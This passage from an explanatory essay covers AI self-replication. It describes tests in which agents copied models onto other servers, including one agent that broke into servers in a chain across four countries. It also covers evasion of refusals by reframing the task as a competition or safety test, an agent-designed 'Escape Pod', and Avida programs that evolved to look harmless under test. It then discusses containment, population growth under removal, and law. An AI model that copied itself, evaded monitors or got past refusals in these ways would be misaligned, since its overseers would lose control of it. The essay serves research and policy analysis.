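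Each of the 32 systems was an open-weight model with a program that let it type commands. The researchers told it to copy itself to a second, simulated computer and gave it the login for requesting one. It could read a folder containing its weights, its code and scripts for starting the model. The researchers had deliberately left some necessary software off the installation list, so the system had to notice what was missing. An attempt counted as a success if the copy ran independently on the second computer and answered a greeting.

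The two best systems each succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts, so their true success rates could be anywhere from about 40 to 90 percent. A model small enough to run on a good personal computer succeeded in 3 of 10. Systems whose models averaged below about 39 on LiveBench, a test of general ability, never succeeded, and better models tended to succeed more often. The ability to self-copy therefore seems to come with general competence at computer work, which makes it hard for a developer to leave out.

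### Breaking in before copying

The Fudan systems had permission to use the second computer. Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested agents that had no such permission. The agents had to find a flaw in a website, use it to take over the site's server, and start a working copy of a model there.

The testers still gave the agent a lot of help. They told it which server to attack, let it run every command without approval, and equipped the server with suitable processors and enough storage. Each website had a single flaw that was fairly easy to exploit and none of the defences that a company would normally add.

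| Model doing the work | Model it copied | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% | 15% |
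| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% | 27% |

The Claude and GPT models copied Qwen rather than themselves, because their own weights stay on their companies' computers. The 81 percent therefore measures skill at reproducing another model, and only the Qwen rows show self-reproduction. Newer models have almost certainly surpassed all these scores.

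Refusals offer little protection against someone who wants a model to copy itself. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of its 124 runs, but Air and colleagues found that they could often get around refusals by describing the task as a competition or a safety test. The owner of an open-weight model can also fine-tune it to stop refusing.

Air and colleagues then tested whether the copies could make further copies. Starting from successful copies of Qwen3.5-122B, the model succeeded at the second step in 9 percent of the runs it did not refuse, and at the third step in 6 percent. In a separate demonstration, they gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on a computer in Canada. It copied itself to a server in the United States, that copy copied itself to a server in Finland, and the Finnish copy did the same to a server in India. Each server had a different flaw. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without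 human intervention, after which the researchers stopped the experiment. One successful chain does not show how often this would happen.

Copies inherited the weights, the agent program and the instruction to continue. They differed slightly because agents chose different folders, startup scripts and settings for them, but there is no evidence that these differences made some copies spread better. Some agents downloaded the public weights from Hugging Face instead of copying the file they already had. A lineage that always did this could not accumulate changes in its weights, because every copy would start from the original public version.

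These tests measure ability, not willingness. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which over half of the models tried to copy themselves when they controlled a group of computers and their work put them under pressure. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes similar set-ups, in which an agent must keep up with changing demand or an automatic process keeps shutting down its services. In a deliberate release, though, a model would copy itself because it was instructed to.

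### What a lasting population would need

Copies form a lasting population only if they appear at least as fast as people remove them. METR's 2024 analysis of rogue replication concerned agents that might sustain such a population. Air and colleagues write that it treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a threat in their own right. Such agents would need weights, computers, money and a way to keep running, and the evidence differs for each.

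An open-weight model can copy itself using weights that anyone can download. A proprietary model would have to steal its weights or train a substitute on its outputs. An agent might also spread without copying any weights, by copying only its instructions and notes and paying a commercial provider to run the model. The provider could cut off its access, at least until the agent learned to switch between providers or fall back on an open-weight model.

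An agent could get computers by breaking into them. If each copy attacked one new server an hour and succeeded a third of the time, as Qwen3.6-27B did in the test, the population would grow by a third every hour and increase a thousandfold in 24 hours. With a success rate of 6 percent, the same increase would take about five days, still less than the ten days that Air and colleagues give as the median time for a company to detect an intruder. But the calculation assumes an endless supply of easy targets. Few servers on the internet have suitable processors, and fewer still are as badly protected as the ones in the test. Air and colleagues think that finding such servers is probably the main obstacle, and they did not test whether agents could find them.

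Renting computers avoids the break-in but costs $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day, for one processor that can run Qwen3.6-27B. Some people think agents could steal the money fairly easily but would have more trouble spending it, because cloud companies can check who their customers are. Others doubt that anyone could police the rental of ordinary AI servers, which thousands of legitimate businesses use.

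The evidence is weakest for continued operation. It was among the skills RepliBench found hardest for models in 2025, and the Palisade experiments had no defenders trying to remove the copies. Large file transfers and heavy processor use could reveal an agent, although both are routine at AI companies.

A "Rogue Replication Timeline" for the forecasting scenario *AI 2027* put the first self-copying agents without human oversight in mid-2026 and had them grow to about 100,000 running copies by November. There was no public sign of such a population by early December. A hidden one is possible, but it would be harder to hide because it would use a lot of computing that other people were paying for.

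### Spore.fun

Spore.fun was a public attempt to make AI agents breed, with the rule that "AI must be created only by AI". Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network, which rents out secure computing, launched it in December 2024. In *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) studied it by reading 17,214 posts by the first agent, tracing transactions and interviewing its developers.

Each agent was a language-model program with a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet. It ran in a protected part of a processor that even the machine's owner could not inspect. At birth it issued its own cryptocurrency token, promoted the token online, and paid for its computing out of the proceeds. Reproduction followed fixed rules:

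1. If the agent's tokens reached a total value of $500,000, the software created a wallet and a token for a child.
2. The child received a copy of its parent's "genome", a file of settings.
3. The design called for random changes to some settings, such as how often the agent posted.
4. An agent that missed the target within a set period, such as 14 days, had to shut itself down for good.

The first agent had two children, Adam and Eve. The third generation had six members, the fourth had four and the fifth had one. The average number of children per agent rose from 2 to 3, then fell to two-thirds and then a quarter. By 18 May 2025 only the first agent was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet.

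Hu and Rong accept that this was not open-ended evolution, meaning the continual appearance of new forms without a built-in end point. It is also doubtful that it showed any adaptation. The clearest improvement was a defence against "snipers" (traders and automated programs that bought up each new token the moment it appeared, leaving none for ordinary buyers). The developers wrote the defences and added them to later generations, so this was redesign by people, although Hu and Rong describe the result as an arms race between predator and prey. They do not identify any random change to the settings that helped a lineage spread.

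Success also depended on things that a child could not inherit. Investors bought Adam's and Eve's tokens almost as soon as they appeared, before either agent had done much to justify the investment. In terms of the Price equation, the number of children varied a lot but probably had little covariance with anything in the genome. Even if some genomes had a modest advantage, chance would have hidden it with only 13 descendants.

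Adam and Eve started with identical code, but their memories diverged because each stored the messages it received and drew on them in later posts. Within two weeks this experience had led them to disagree about whether people should help to design their children. Adam opposed any "human-interaction features", while Eve welcomed suggestions. Tong then made the difference heritable by setting different rules for their descendants. The agents' memories were also easy to corrupt, since people could make an agent repeat an insult by sending it the same phrase many times.

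*Conversable Complexity* (2026) notes that the selection pressure in Spore.fun came from markets, attention and contact with people, with no predefined benchmark. Spore.fun is therefore closer to uncontrolled selection than the Darwin Gödel Machine is. Still, the developers set the $500,000 target, repaired the agents and could shut any of them down. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), token holders could also vote on what a child would be like, which is a form of selective breeding.

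### OpenLife

In *OpenLife*, a comparable project, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks. The agents had to earn money to keep running, but they did not reproduce. The researchers removed a standard instruction not to pursue self-preservation or replication, and gave the agents a starting budget of $600. Every call to the language model cost money, and an agent that ran out would count as dead.

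None of the agents earned enough to keep going, so the researchers began paying them an allowance of $15 a day. The first income came on day 85, when a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays by an agent named sami. The $5 would rent the processor for Qwen3.6-27B for two and a half to five hours. Masumori and colleagues observed that a model good at solving assigned problems can be much worse at finding problems whose solution would keep it running. The agents also met obstacles such as phone verification, and people had to create accounts for them and repair failures.

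The agents did change themselves by rewriting the files that described who they were and how they should act, and each later session started from the new version. After running into scams, they began recording how much they trusted each contact. They also designed an "Escape Pod" procedure, which would let an encrypted copy of an agent move elsewhere only after the group agreed that the agent's computer had failed. These self-made changes are close to Arthur's picture of a single system that keeps its gains, except that the allowance protected agents whose changes were not profitable.

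Some of the same researchers had already built the missing part, a self-copying program. *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (2024) describes the program, which they ran on a blockchain test network in 2022. They report that it worked, but currency on a test network has no real value, so the program did not have to survive in an actual economy.

### Computer viruses and worms

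A much larger experiment has been running since the 1980s. Boudry calls computer viruses and worms a "natural experiment in self-propagating software", with billions of machines available to infect. (A worm spreads between computers by itself, while a virus attaches itself to other files.)

Almost all variation in computer viruses comes from people. An author publishes a virus, others alter it, and the altered versions compete. Some authors also build variation into the program. A polymorphic virus encrypts its code with a different key each time it copies itself, so that antivirus software cannot recognise the encrypted code. The decrypted program is usually the same in every copy. Because each copy gets a new key, an encrypted form that happens to evade detection is not passed on, and selection cannot improve it.

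Working variants of computer viruses have occasionally arisen by accident. In the 1990s, many viruses were macros, small programs inside Microsoft Word documents. Word sometimes damaged a macro while saving it, and some damaged viruses could still spread. Antivirus researchers catalogued them as new variants. These viruses met even the strictest wording of premise 1, self-reproduction with heritable error, but they remained minor versions of programs that people had written. Meeting that premise is evidently not enough for evolution to produce anything dangerous.

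Hu and Rong suggest that an open environment might avoid the levelling-off seen in Tierra and Avida. But computer viruses have had the whole internet for decades and have not evolved. A likelier obstacle than a closed environment is that most random changes break ordinary software. A worm that depends on one security flaw also cannot usually reach another flaw by a series of small changes that each work, so when the first flaw is closed, a person has to write the next worm.

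AI agents could remove both limits. The forum post *The Agentic Clusterfuck* predicts outbreaks like those of the early 2000s and argues that if agents can learn and the successful ones replicate, selection will favour the best replicators. Rewording a plain-language instruction is much less likely to break it than changing a byte is to break machine code. An agent can also test a change before keeping it.

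### Whether defence would keep pace

Boudry thinks that someone will probably release self-copying AI, by accident or on purpose, and that people might never get rid of it completely. He does not expect a catastrophe. New viruses gain a temporary advantage, defenders learn to recognise them, and neither side wins for good. He expects the same with escaped AI, provided that obedient AI systems help to hunt it down.

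The record supports him less well over minutes than over decades. In January 2003 the Slammer worm infected over 90 percent of vulnerable machines within about ten minutes, before anyone could react. Defenders recovered because the worm had only one method of attack and did nothing but spread. Slammer was only 376 bytes long, while Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes and needs up to an hour to install, which gives defenders more time and more to notice.

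The comparison becomes weaker if the worm can work out new attacks. Boudry describes a contest in which some people write viruses and others write defences, so both sides improve at roughly human speed. In the Palisade chain, the same model exploited three different flaws without a new version from its author. Fixing one flaw would have stopped Slammer, but that model would have searched for another.

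Boudry's exception is an escaped AI that improves itself so fast that it wins before anyone can respond. He finds this implausible, since parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, or predators their prey. He admits one counterexample, the large animals that early humans hunted to extinction, but argues that humans, unlike those animals, would have capable AI to help them against an escaped one.

How much an escaped system could improve would depend on what it changed. A reader of Boudry's essay objected that training an advanced model takes so much computing that an escaped system could hardly hide it. That seems right for training a new model from scratch. But rewriting instructions, notes and the agent program takes very little computing, and Air and colleagues expect better agent programs to raise success rates at both breaking in and copying. An escaped agent could therefore adapt its methods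 long before it could build a more intelligent successor. Defenders can use the same improvements, usually with stronger models and more computers, so Boudry may still be right about who wins. The history of computer viruses can't settle the question, because no virus has been able to do the programming that its author did.

### Which conditions each case meets

The cases differ in which parts of an evolutionary process they contain:

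| Case | Copying | Heredity | Variation | Sustained selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan and Palisade tests | Yes, onto computers that testers had prepared | Yes, of weights and agent program | Small differences in set-up, with no known effect on success | No, the tests ended after a few copies |
| Spore.fun | Yes, by a rule in the software | Yes, of a settings file | Planned random changes, separate memories and developers' repairs | No, the lineages died out within five generations |
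| OpenLife | No | Only from one session of an agent to its next | Yes, agents rewrote their own files | No, an allowance kept them running |
| Viruses and worms | Yes, on real computers for decades | Yes, usually exact | Mostly from authors, rarely from damage | Some strains outlast others, but gains rarely build up without an author |

Deliberate self-copying is therefore already possible, so premise 2's exception matters in practice. None of these projects has produced cumulative selection among AI systems. But the Qwen agents in the Palisade tests could copy themselves, and the OpenLife agents could revise their own instructions, although five of the six OpenLife agents ran on proprietary models whose weights they could not access. If someone released an agent that had both abilities and ran on an open-weight model, each attempt to remove it would favour copies that had rewritten themselves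 in ways that made them harder to find.

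## Technical limits on copying and on variation

An agent's copies can build up changes by selection only if the agent can both copy itself and rewrite its own instructions. Engineers can therefore try to prevent copying, or allow it but make sure that every copy is identical. Most proposals for AI concentrate on preventing copying. The second strategy comes from an older field, the design of self-replicating machines.

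### Machines designed not to evolve

In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) discuss replicators that would manufacture products molecule by molecule. Replication would make such machines very productive, so Freitas and Merkle wanted to keep it and suppress "evolvability", the capacity to produce heritable variants. They distinguish units of evolution, which multiply, pass on their traits and vary, from units of selection, which multiply and pass on their traits but do not vary. If all the machines have the same design and copy it exactly, selection has no differences to act on.

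Each machine would follow a digital blueprint, and a checksum in the replication program would serve as an activation key. If a blueprint had changed, its checksum would be wrong, and the machine would stop building, mark itself for disposal or destroy itself. Ordinary file transfers use checksums to decide whether to try again, but this one would prevent any machine with a changed blueprint from reproducing.

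Freitas and Merkle also want designs to be brittle, so that a small change produces a machine that doesn't work at all. They quote Yudkowsky's argument that this is feasible. Every organism descends from a long line of slightly different ancestors that all worked, so designs close to a working organism often work too. An engineer reaches a design by a large jump, so there is no such reason for similar designs to work. Nobody should therefore use an evolutionary algorithm to design a replicator that is supposed to stay the same.

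If the two safeguards are independent, their failure rates multiply. For example, if the checksum missed one damaged blueprint in a billion, and one damaged blueprint in a million still described a working replicator, then one in 10^15 damaged blueprints would start a mutant line.

Several of their other recommendations restrict the ways in which information can pass between machines:

- Replicators should not reproduce sexually, because mixing two blueprints produces new combinations.
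- Different kinds of replicator should not exchange parts of their blueprints.
- Replicators should learn little from their surroundings and pass little memory to their offspring.

Freitas and Merkle also mention a "broadcast architecture", in which the blueprint stays outside the machines and they do not copy it.

Even a perfect blueprint might not prevent heritable faults. The engineer C. Phoenix pointed out that a badly built robot arm might build other arms with the same fault. Yudkowsky compared this to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold without any change in DNA. A checksum of the blueprint would not detect such a fault.

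Freitas and Merkle accept that evolvable machines would probably improve faster than centrally planned ones. A developer who followed their advice would therefore probably improve its machines more slowly, and a competitor might not follow it.

### Replicating machines on the Moon

Ellery and Eiben, in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, applied similar ideas to a machine that would build copies of itself from lunar rock. If each machine built two others in every generation, 13 generations would produce about two million. They proposed several layers of protection, modelled on the Royal Navy's layered air defences:

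- **Error-correcting codes.** The blueprint includes extra bits that allow the copier to find and repair damage. A machine might also carry five copies of its most important instructions.
- **Fixed neural weights.** Engineers train the machines' controllers in advance, and the machines cannot learn afterwards.
- **No transmitters.** Machines can receive messages but cannot send them to one another, so they cannot pool their computing power.
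- **A kill switch on the Moon.** Tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium come from a central supply near the south pole, which the operators can cut off.
- **A kill switch on Earth.** The machines need sodium and chlorine, which are scarce on the Moon, so they depend on shipments of salt.

They also considered making all the machines in one central factory, but rejected this as impractical because it would remove the exponential growth that made replication attractive. Another possible safeguard is a counter that limits the number of generations, like the limit on how often many human cells can divide.

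Fixed weights turned out to conflict with another part of the design. The machines would print their own circuits, and because no two printed circuits would be exactly alike, each controller would need small adjustments to its weights. Any mechanism for making those adjustments would also be a mechanism for learning.

Ellery and Eiben consider an error rate of one in 10^15 bits desirable. At that rate, about one in a million copies of a billion-bit blueprint would contain an error, so a population of two million would include about two altered machines. Most such errors would be harmless or break the machine. The rate could be even lower, because a linear increase in the resources used for error correction reduces the error rate exponentially. Even so, Ellery and Eiben say that on one reading they have slowed evolution rather than halted it.

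The kill switches have an advantage over the codes because a mutation might disable a checksum or generation counter inside the machine, but it cannot supply missing sodium. A mutant could escape only by finding another source of sodium or by no longer needing any. But as the colony grew, the supply centres would become bottlenecks, and the colony's operators would be tempted to add more of them.

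### Which measures work for software

Changes to the blueprint on the Moon would be accidents, but people change AI models on purpose, and agents rewrite their own instructions. Anyone who can edit a program can also delete its checksum test or compute a new checksum for the altered version.

A digital signature is harder to forge because making one requires the developer's secret key. The developer uses this key to compute a number from the file, and anyone can check the number with a matching public key. If somebody alters the file, the old signature no longer fits. But a signature prevents copying only if the receiving computer refuses to run unsigned files. A cloud company can set up its computers to do this, but a criminal can run a server without the check.

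Brittleness hardly applies to large AI models. Ellery and Eiben cite experiments in Avida showing that a self-copying program cannot evolve if every possible mutation stops it from copying itself. Large models, however, still work after a developer rounds nearly all their weights, fine-tunes them or averages them with a related model. A developer might try to build a model that fails when fine-tuned, but fine-tuning is one of the main reasons people download open-weight models.

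Most AI models have fixed weights once they are in use, but an agent's notes can still change. Like the badly built robot arm, the notes pass on traits that the blueprint does not contain. The company running an agent could give every copy blank notes and the original instructions, but it would lose whatever the agent had learned. It could not enforce this on an agent that had escaped.

An agent that uses a company's model over the internet is close to the broadcast design, because its copies don't include the model's weights. As with the salt supply, the company can stop the copies by cutting off their access, whatever they have written in their notes, unless they can switch to another model.

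### Controlling reproduction

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's first proposal in their PNAS paper is to keep reproduction under centralised human control that is "absolute and complete", according to the summary from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. In their abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, they also propose treating model variants as genetic material and changing selection pressures so that they do not favour deception or loss of control.

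The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes three safeguards. "Gating" replication would mean that a person had to approve before an AI system deployed itself or began hosting itself on a computer. Treating variants as genetic material would mean reviewing them and recording where they came from, including merged models and adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change how a model behaves. Routine tests would be meant to make deception a disadvantage.

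A company that starts thousands of instances an hour cannot have someone approve each one. An approval requirement would have to apply to rarer events, such as putting the weights on a computer outside the company or releasing a variant with new instructions. The requirement should also take effect before AI reaches human intelligence since, as *Robot Evolution* points out, even evolving robots with the intelligence of animals could do serious harm.

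Rana and Singh propose that developers of high-impact agents keep a history of each agent's genetic material, meaning its instructions, memory, tools, adapters, merges and reward models (models that score answers during training). No agent could obtain cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision. Each variant would carry a signature that its issuer could revoke, and a separate system would log the agent's riskiest actions. Developers would also set tests in advance to check whether an agent still accepts shutdown in unfamiliar conditions.

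If a variant turns out to be harmful, such records let its maker find and withdraw the versions that descend from it, though they do not prevent variation. Without records, somebody would have to test every model that might be related, and could easily miss a trait that appears only under certain instructions.

### Protecting weights and checking customers

A developer that keeps a model's weights secret can encrypt them, limit who may read them, and run agents in a part of the system that has no access to them. Such an agent may help millions of users but cannot produce a working copy of its model. It fails what Freitas and Merkle call the "fertility test", which checks whether a machine's offspring can reproduce.

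Developers can also limit how much data leaves their computers. Suppose a model sends a million answers a day, averaging two kilobytes each, for a total of two gigabytes. A 144-gigabyte weights file is as large as 72 days of answers. If a thief first reduced each weight from two bytes to half a byte, the file would still equal 18 days of answers. A limit slightly above normal traffic would slow a secret transfer and give the company time to notice it. The limit would not prevent distillation, which needs only the answers.

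Besides verifying their customers' identities, computing providers could require a named person to approve large rentals. They could also look for accounts that install a model and immediately rent more machines to install it again.

These checks would be weaker if an agent could keep trying. If each provider independently turned away a disguised agent 90 percent of the time, an agent that applied to 22 providers would have about a 90 percent chance (1 − 0.9^22) of being accepted by at least one. It would help if providers shared information about rejected applications. But an agent that had taken over an honest customer's account might not have to pass an identity check.

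Releasing a model's weights affects these measures in different ways:

| Measure | If the developer keeps the weights | If the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Central control of copying | Possible, as long as the weights do not leak | Impossible, because anyone with the file can copy it |
| Human approval before self-deployment | The developer can require it | Each user can require it, or remove the requirement |
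| Records and signatures for variants | They can cover every authorised variant | They cover only variants whose makers cooperate |
| Fixed weights | The developer can enforce them | Anyone can fine-tune the model |
| Protection of weights | The main barrier to copying | No longer useful for that model |
| Checks by computing providers | A second barrier if the weights leak | The main remaining barrier for large models, but not for those that run on a personal computer |

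"Absolute and complete" control is therefore no longer possible for models whose weights are public. Containing them depends on whether defenders can remove unauthorised copies faster than new ones appear.

### When escaped copies die out

Epidemiologists have a simple way to describe this race. Let R be the average number of further copies that an escaped copy makes before somebody removes it. One escape leads to R copies in the next generation, R² in the one after that, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total is

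R + R² + R³ + … = R/(1 − R).

This comes to 4 further copies for R = 0.8 and 19 for R = 0.95. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* gives the matching formula for disease outbreaks, 1/(1 − R), which is larger by one because it includes the first case.

In both examples the line dies out. But suppose one copy in 1,000 is a variant with R above 1, perhaps because it hides better. A thousand separate escapes would then produce 4,000 further copies and about 4 such variants if R is 0.8, or 19,000 copies and about 19 variants if R is 0.95.

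Some of these variants would die out by chance. In the standard model, a line that starts with a single copy and has R above 1 still has a 1/R chance of dying out, because somebody may remove the first few copies before they spread. At R = 1.5, two in three lines would die out.

| R of ordinary copies | Further copies per escape | Variants from 1,000 escapes | Variants expected to found lasting lines | Chance of at least one lasting line |
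|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | About 28% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 4 | 1.3 | About 73% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 19 | 6.3 | Over 99% |

*The role of evolution in the emergence of infectious diseases* (Antia et al., 2003) makes the same point about animal diseases that infect people. A rise in R that is too small to start an epidemic still increases the number of people who catch the disease. Each infection gives the pathogen another chance to adapt to humans, so the probability that it evolves an R above 1 can rise markedly.

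The difference is larger if spreading requires more than one change. *Emergence failure of early epidemics* models a pathogen whose R stays below 1 until the last of several successive mutations. Suppose an escaped AI system needs two changes to spread, each of which occurs in one copy in 1,000, and the first has no effect on R. A thousand escapes would then produce an average of 0.016 variants with both changes if R is 0.8, and 0.36 if R is 0.95. The higher R therefore produces more than 22 times as many dangerous variants, compared with nearly five times as many when only one change is needed.

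Nobody knows the real values for AI, and one in 1,000 is only an illustration. The rate of variation might not be fixed, either. A virus's mutations don't become more useful when its relatives are dying, but an agent that found its copies disappearing could work out why and change its methods, perhaps making both changes at once. A person who deliberately released an agent could also test it privately until its R was above 1, and it would then need no further evolution to spread.

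### Does containment breed resistance?

In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that unless control of evolving AI is "100% efficient", it will select for the ability to evade it, just as widespread use of antibiotics promotes resistance. Boudry agrees that attempts to eradicate escaped AI would have this effect.

The calculation supports part of this argument. Suppose that without containment, every copy makes two more, whether or not it is good at hiding. Hiding then brings no advantage. If defenders start removing copies, so that ordinary ones have an R of 0.8 and good hiders have an R of 1.5, containment creates selection for hiding, because the hiders leave nearly twice as many descendants.

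But containment also reduces the number of copies in which a variant that is good at hiding could arise. Without containment, one escape leads to 2,046 further copies within ten generations, and the number keeps doubling. With an R of 0.8, one escape leads to four further copies on average, and usually none of them is a variant, so even strong selection for evasion may have nothing to act on.

A line of copies can die out even if defenders do not stop every copy. If each copy would otherwise make five more, defenders need to prevent just over 80 percent of them, since 5 × 0.2 = 1. Containment that almost achieves this would be the most dangerous kind. If each copy still makes 1.1 more on average (R = 1.1), an average escape leads to about 150,000 further copies over 100 generations. If one in 1,000 is a variant, about 150 variants arise, and any that are harder to remove have an advantage.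 An antibiotic dose too weak to clear an infection creates a similar situation.

The antibiotic comparison is therefore right about the direction of selection, but "100% efficient" is too strict a requirement for a single escape. It is closer to correct if escapes keep happening. At an R of 0.8 and one variant per 1,000 copies, ten escapes would have only about a 4 percent chance of producing a variant, while 10,000 escapes would produce about 40 variants. Reducing the number of escapes is as useful as removing copies quickly, and open-weight release makes escapes harder to limit because anyone can start a new line.

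Live vaccines show that an R below 1 may not stay below 1. The oral polio vaccine contains weakened viruses that can pass from one person to another. According to *A general framework for modelling the impact of co-infections on pathogen evolution*, the vaccine is designed to have an R below 1 but can evolve to spread more easily. A safety test before release would not detect this change, because it happens later.

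Biologists who engineer bacteria for use outdoors have tried to contain them genetically, for example by making them depend on a nutrient that is missing in the wild or by adding genes that kill any cell that escapes. The best laboratory system lets through about one cell in 10^11, according to *From domination to partnership*. A litre of dense culture can hold about 10^12 cells, so about ten would still escape.

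Combining several independent dependencies makes escape much rarer. If one cell in a million can overcome each of two dependencies, only one in 10^12 can overcome both. *Decision pathways for genetically modified phosphate-solubilizing bacteria* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that such designs can push the rate of escape below detectable levels, but warns that predictions of this rate rest on strong assumptions. Independence is probably the most doubtful assumption for AI. An approval gate, a log and a limit on outgoing data amount to a single barrier if the same stolen administrator password can switch them all off.

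*From domination to partnership* reports that in the few large past releases of engineered bacteria, the bacteria quickly declined or were assimilated, with no evidence of runaway spread. These outcomes were less alarming than the escape rates might suggest. An organism that has escaped its controls still has to compete with others better adapted to the place. An escaped AI agent would likewise have to find money and processors that other people were already using.

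Ellery and Eiben go further than the antibiotic argument and say that partial control is more dangerous than none because it creates an illusion of control. In the table above, any reduction in R makes a lasting line less likely, which suggests that partial control is safer than none. But they are right about the illusion. With an R of 0.95, defenders might watch hundreds of escaped lines die out and conclude that their methods worked, even though the next few hundred were likely to include a variant that could spread.

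### Programs that played dead

One case from Avida closely fits the antibiotic argument. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes how the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to stop Avida's programs from evolving to copy themselves faster, because he wanted to study another effect of mutation. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

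Copying speeds stayed level at first and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always gave the programs the same inputs, which they did not normally receive elsewhere. Some programs had evolved to recognise these inputs and stop copying themselves. They appeared harmless in the test, so the system returned them to the population, where they copied themselves quickly.

He then gave the test the same random inputs that the programs received elsewhere. This helped, but speeds continued to rise. Some programs had evolved to perform Avida's speed-boosting tasks only part of the time, using the random inputs like coin tosses. A program that did a task half the time had a 50 percent chance of appearing slow in the test and passing it.

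Repeating the test ten times would have caught most of those programs, since only about one in 1,000 would look slow every time. But a program that did the task 5 percent of the time would have a 60 percent chance of passing all ten tests. It would gain less speed by doing the task so rarely, so more testing would limit the cheating but not end it.

Nobody had designed the programs to deceive, and they were far too simple to understand that they were being tested. The test itself created the selection pressure by deleting fast programs that showed their speed and sparing those that didn't. The population was otherwise thriving and constantly mutating. Partial control works worst under these conditions, much as it does when R is slightly above 1.

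Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each lineage in the main population and deleting any program that was about to outpace its ancestors. He could do this because he could see every program, knew its parent and could delete it at once. A developer that keeps its model's weights and complete lineage records could have nearly the same knowledge of and control over its own agents. Nobody has the records or access needed to do this for copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers.

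## Laws and rules against AI self-replication

Where developers cannot find or delete the copies of a model, premise 3 has to rely on the law. Scientists and campaigners have proposed bans on AI self-replication, but as of December 2026 the laws on advanced AI in the European Union, California and New York do not ban it. These laws require developers to assess certain risks and report some kinds of incident. In the EU, the risks explicitly include self-replication.

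### Calls for a ban

The Asilomar AI Principles, which researchers drew up at a conference in California in 2017, include an early rule on self-replication. Under this rule, AI systems that improve or copy themselves in ways that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity should be subject to "strict safety and control measures". The rule is voluntary and does not ban such systems.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, went further in Beijing in March 2024. Its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) states that AI systems should not even be able to copy or improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". The rule covers exact copies and "new AI systems of similar or greater abilities". According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*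 (2024), the participants included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, who have all won computing's Turing Award.

Read literally, the rule limits what systems can do, whether or not they ever do it. Eleven of the 32 systems in the Fudan tests copied themselves at least once, so their developers would have broken the rule even if no copy escaped. The rule also requires both approval and assistance, so an agent that had permission to copy itself but needed no help would still break it.

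The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, urges governments to agree on binding limits by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it. The call does not mention self-replication, but the questions and answers published alongside it and its French version, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, give as an example of a possible limit a ban on developing or deploying systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". The organisers say they do not endorse any specific red line. By early December, governments had not reached an agreement.

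The World Economic Forum (2025) gives "engaging in unauthorized self-replication" as an example of a red line. This restricts behaviour, so a system that could copy itself but never did so without permission would comply. The restriction is much easier to satisfy than the Beijing rule, but a regulator might not discover a violation until a copy was running elsewhere.

### What the laws require

Recital 110 of the EU's AI Act mentions the risk of models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models". Recitals explain a law's purpose and do not impose duties, but the Act's articles require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" (large-scale) risks.

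The European Commission (2025) published a code of practice that lists the ability to self-replicate as a possible source of risk, and self-replication as one way people could lose control of a model. Companies that sign the code must assess the risk of losing control of each of their most capable models. They use their own criteria to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and if they decide it is, they may release a model that can copy itself.

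Signatories must also report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. Under the code, such breaches include "(self-)exfiltration", in which the model itself or an unauthorised person accesses the weights in secure storage or moves them out. An escape stopped in time counts only as a near miss. The company must then update its risk report on the model if the near miss undermines its reasons for calling the risk acceptable.

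Developers must comply with the Act even if they don't sign the voluntary code. If a company has signed, the European Commission mainly checks whether it follows the code. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models and order corrective measures since 2 August 2026. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer that ignored the risk of self-replication could therefore face corrective orders or fines, even though the Act does not forbid self-replication.

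The Act bans some uses of AI outright, such as certain kinds of manipulation and social scoring. The latest bans took effect on 2 December 2026 and cover sexual content made without consent and child sexual abuse material, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

*California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, and it does not mention self-replication. Its closest provision concerns a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". This counts as a catastrophic risk only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

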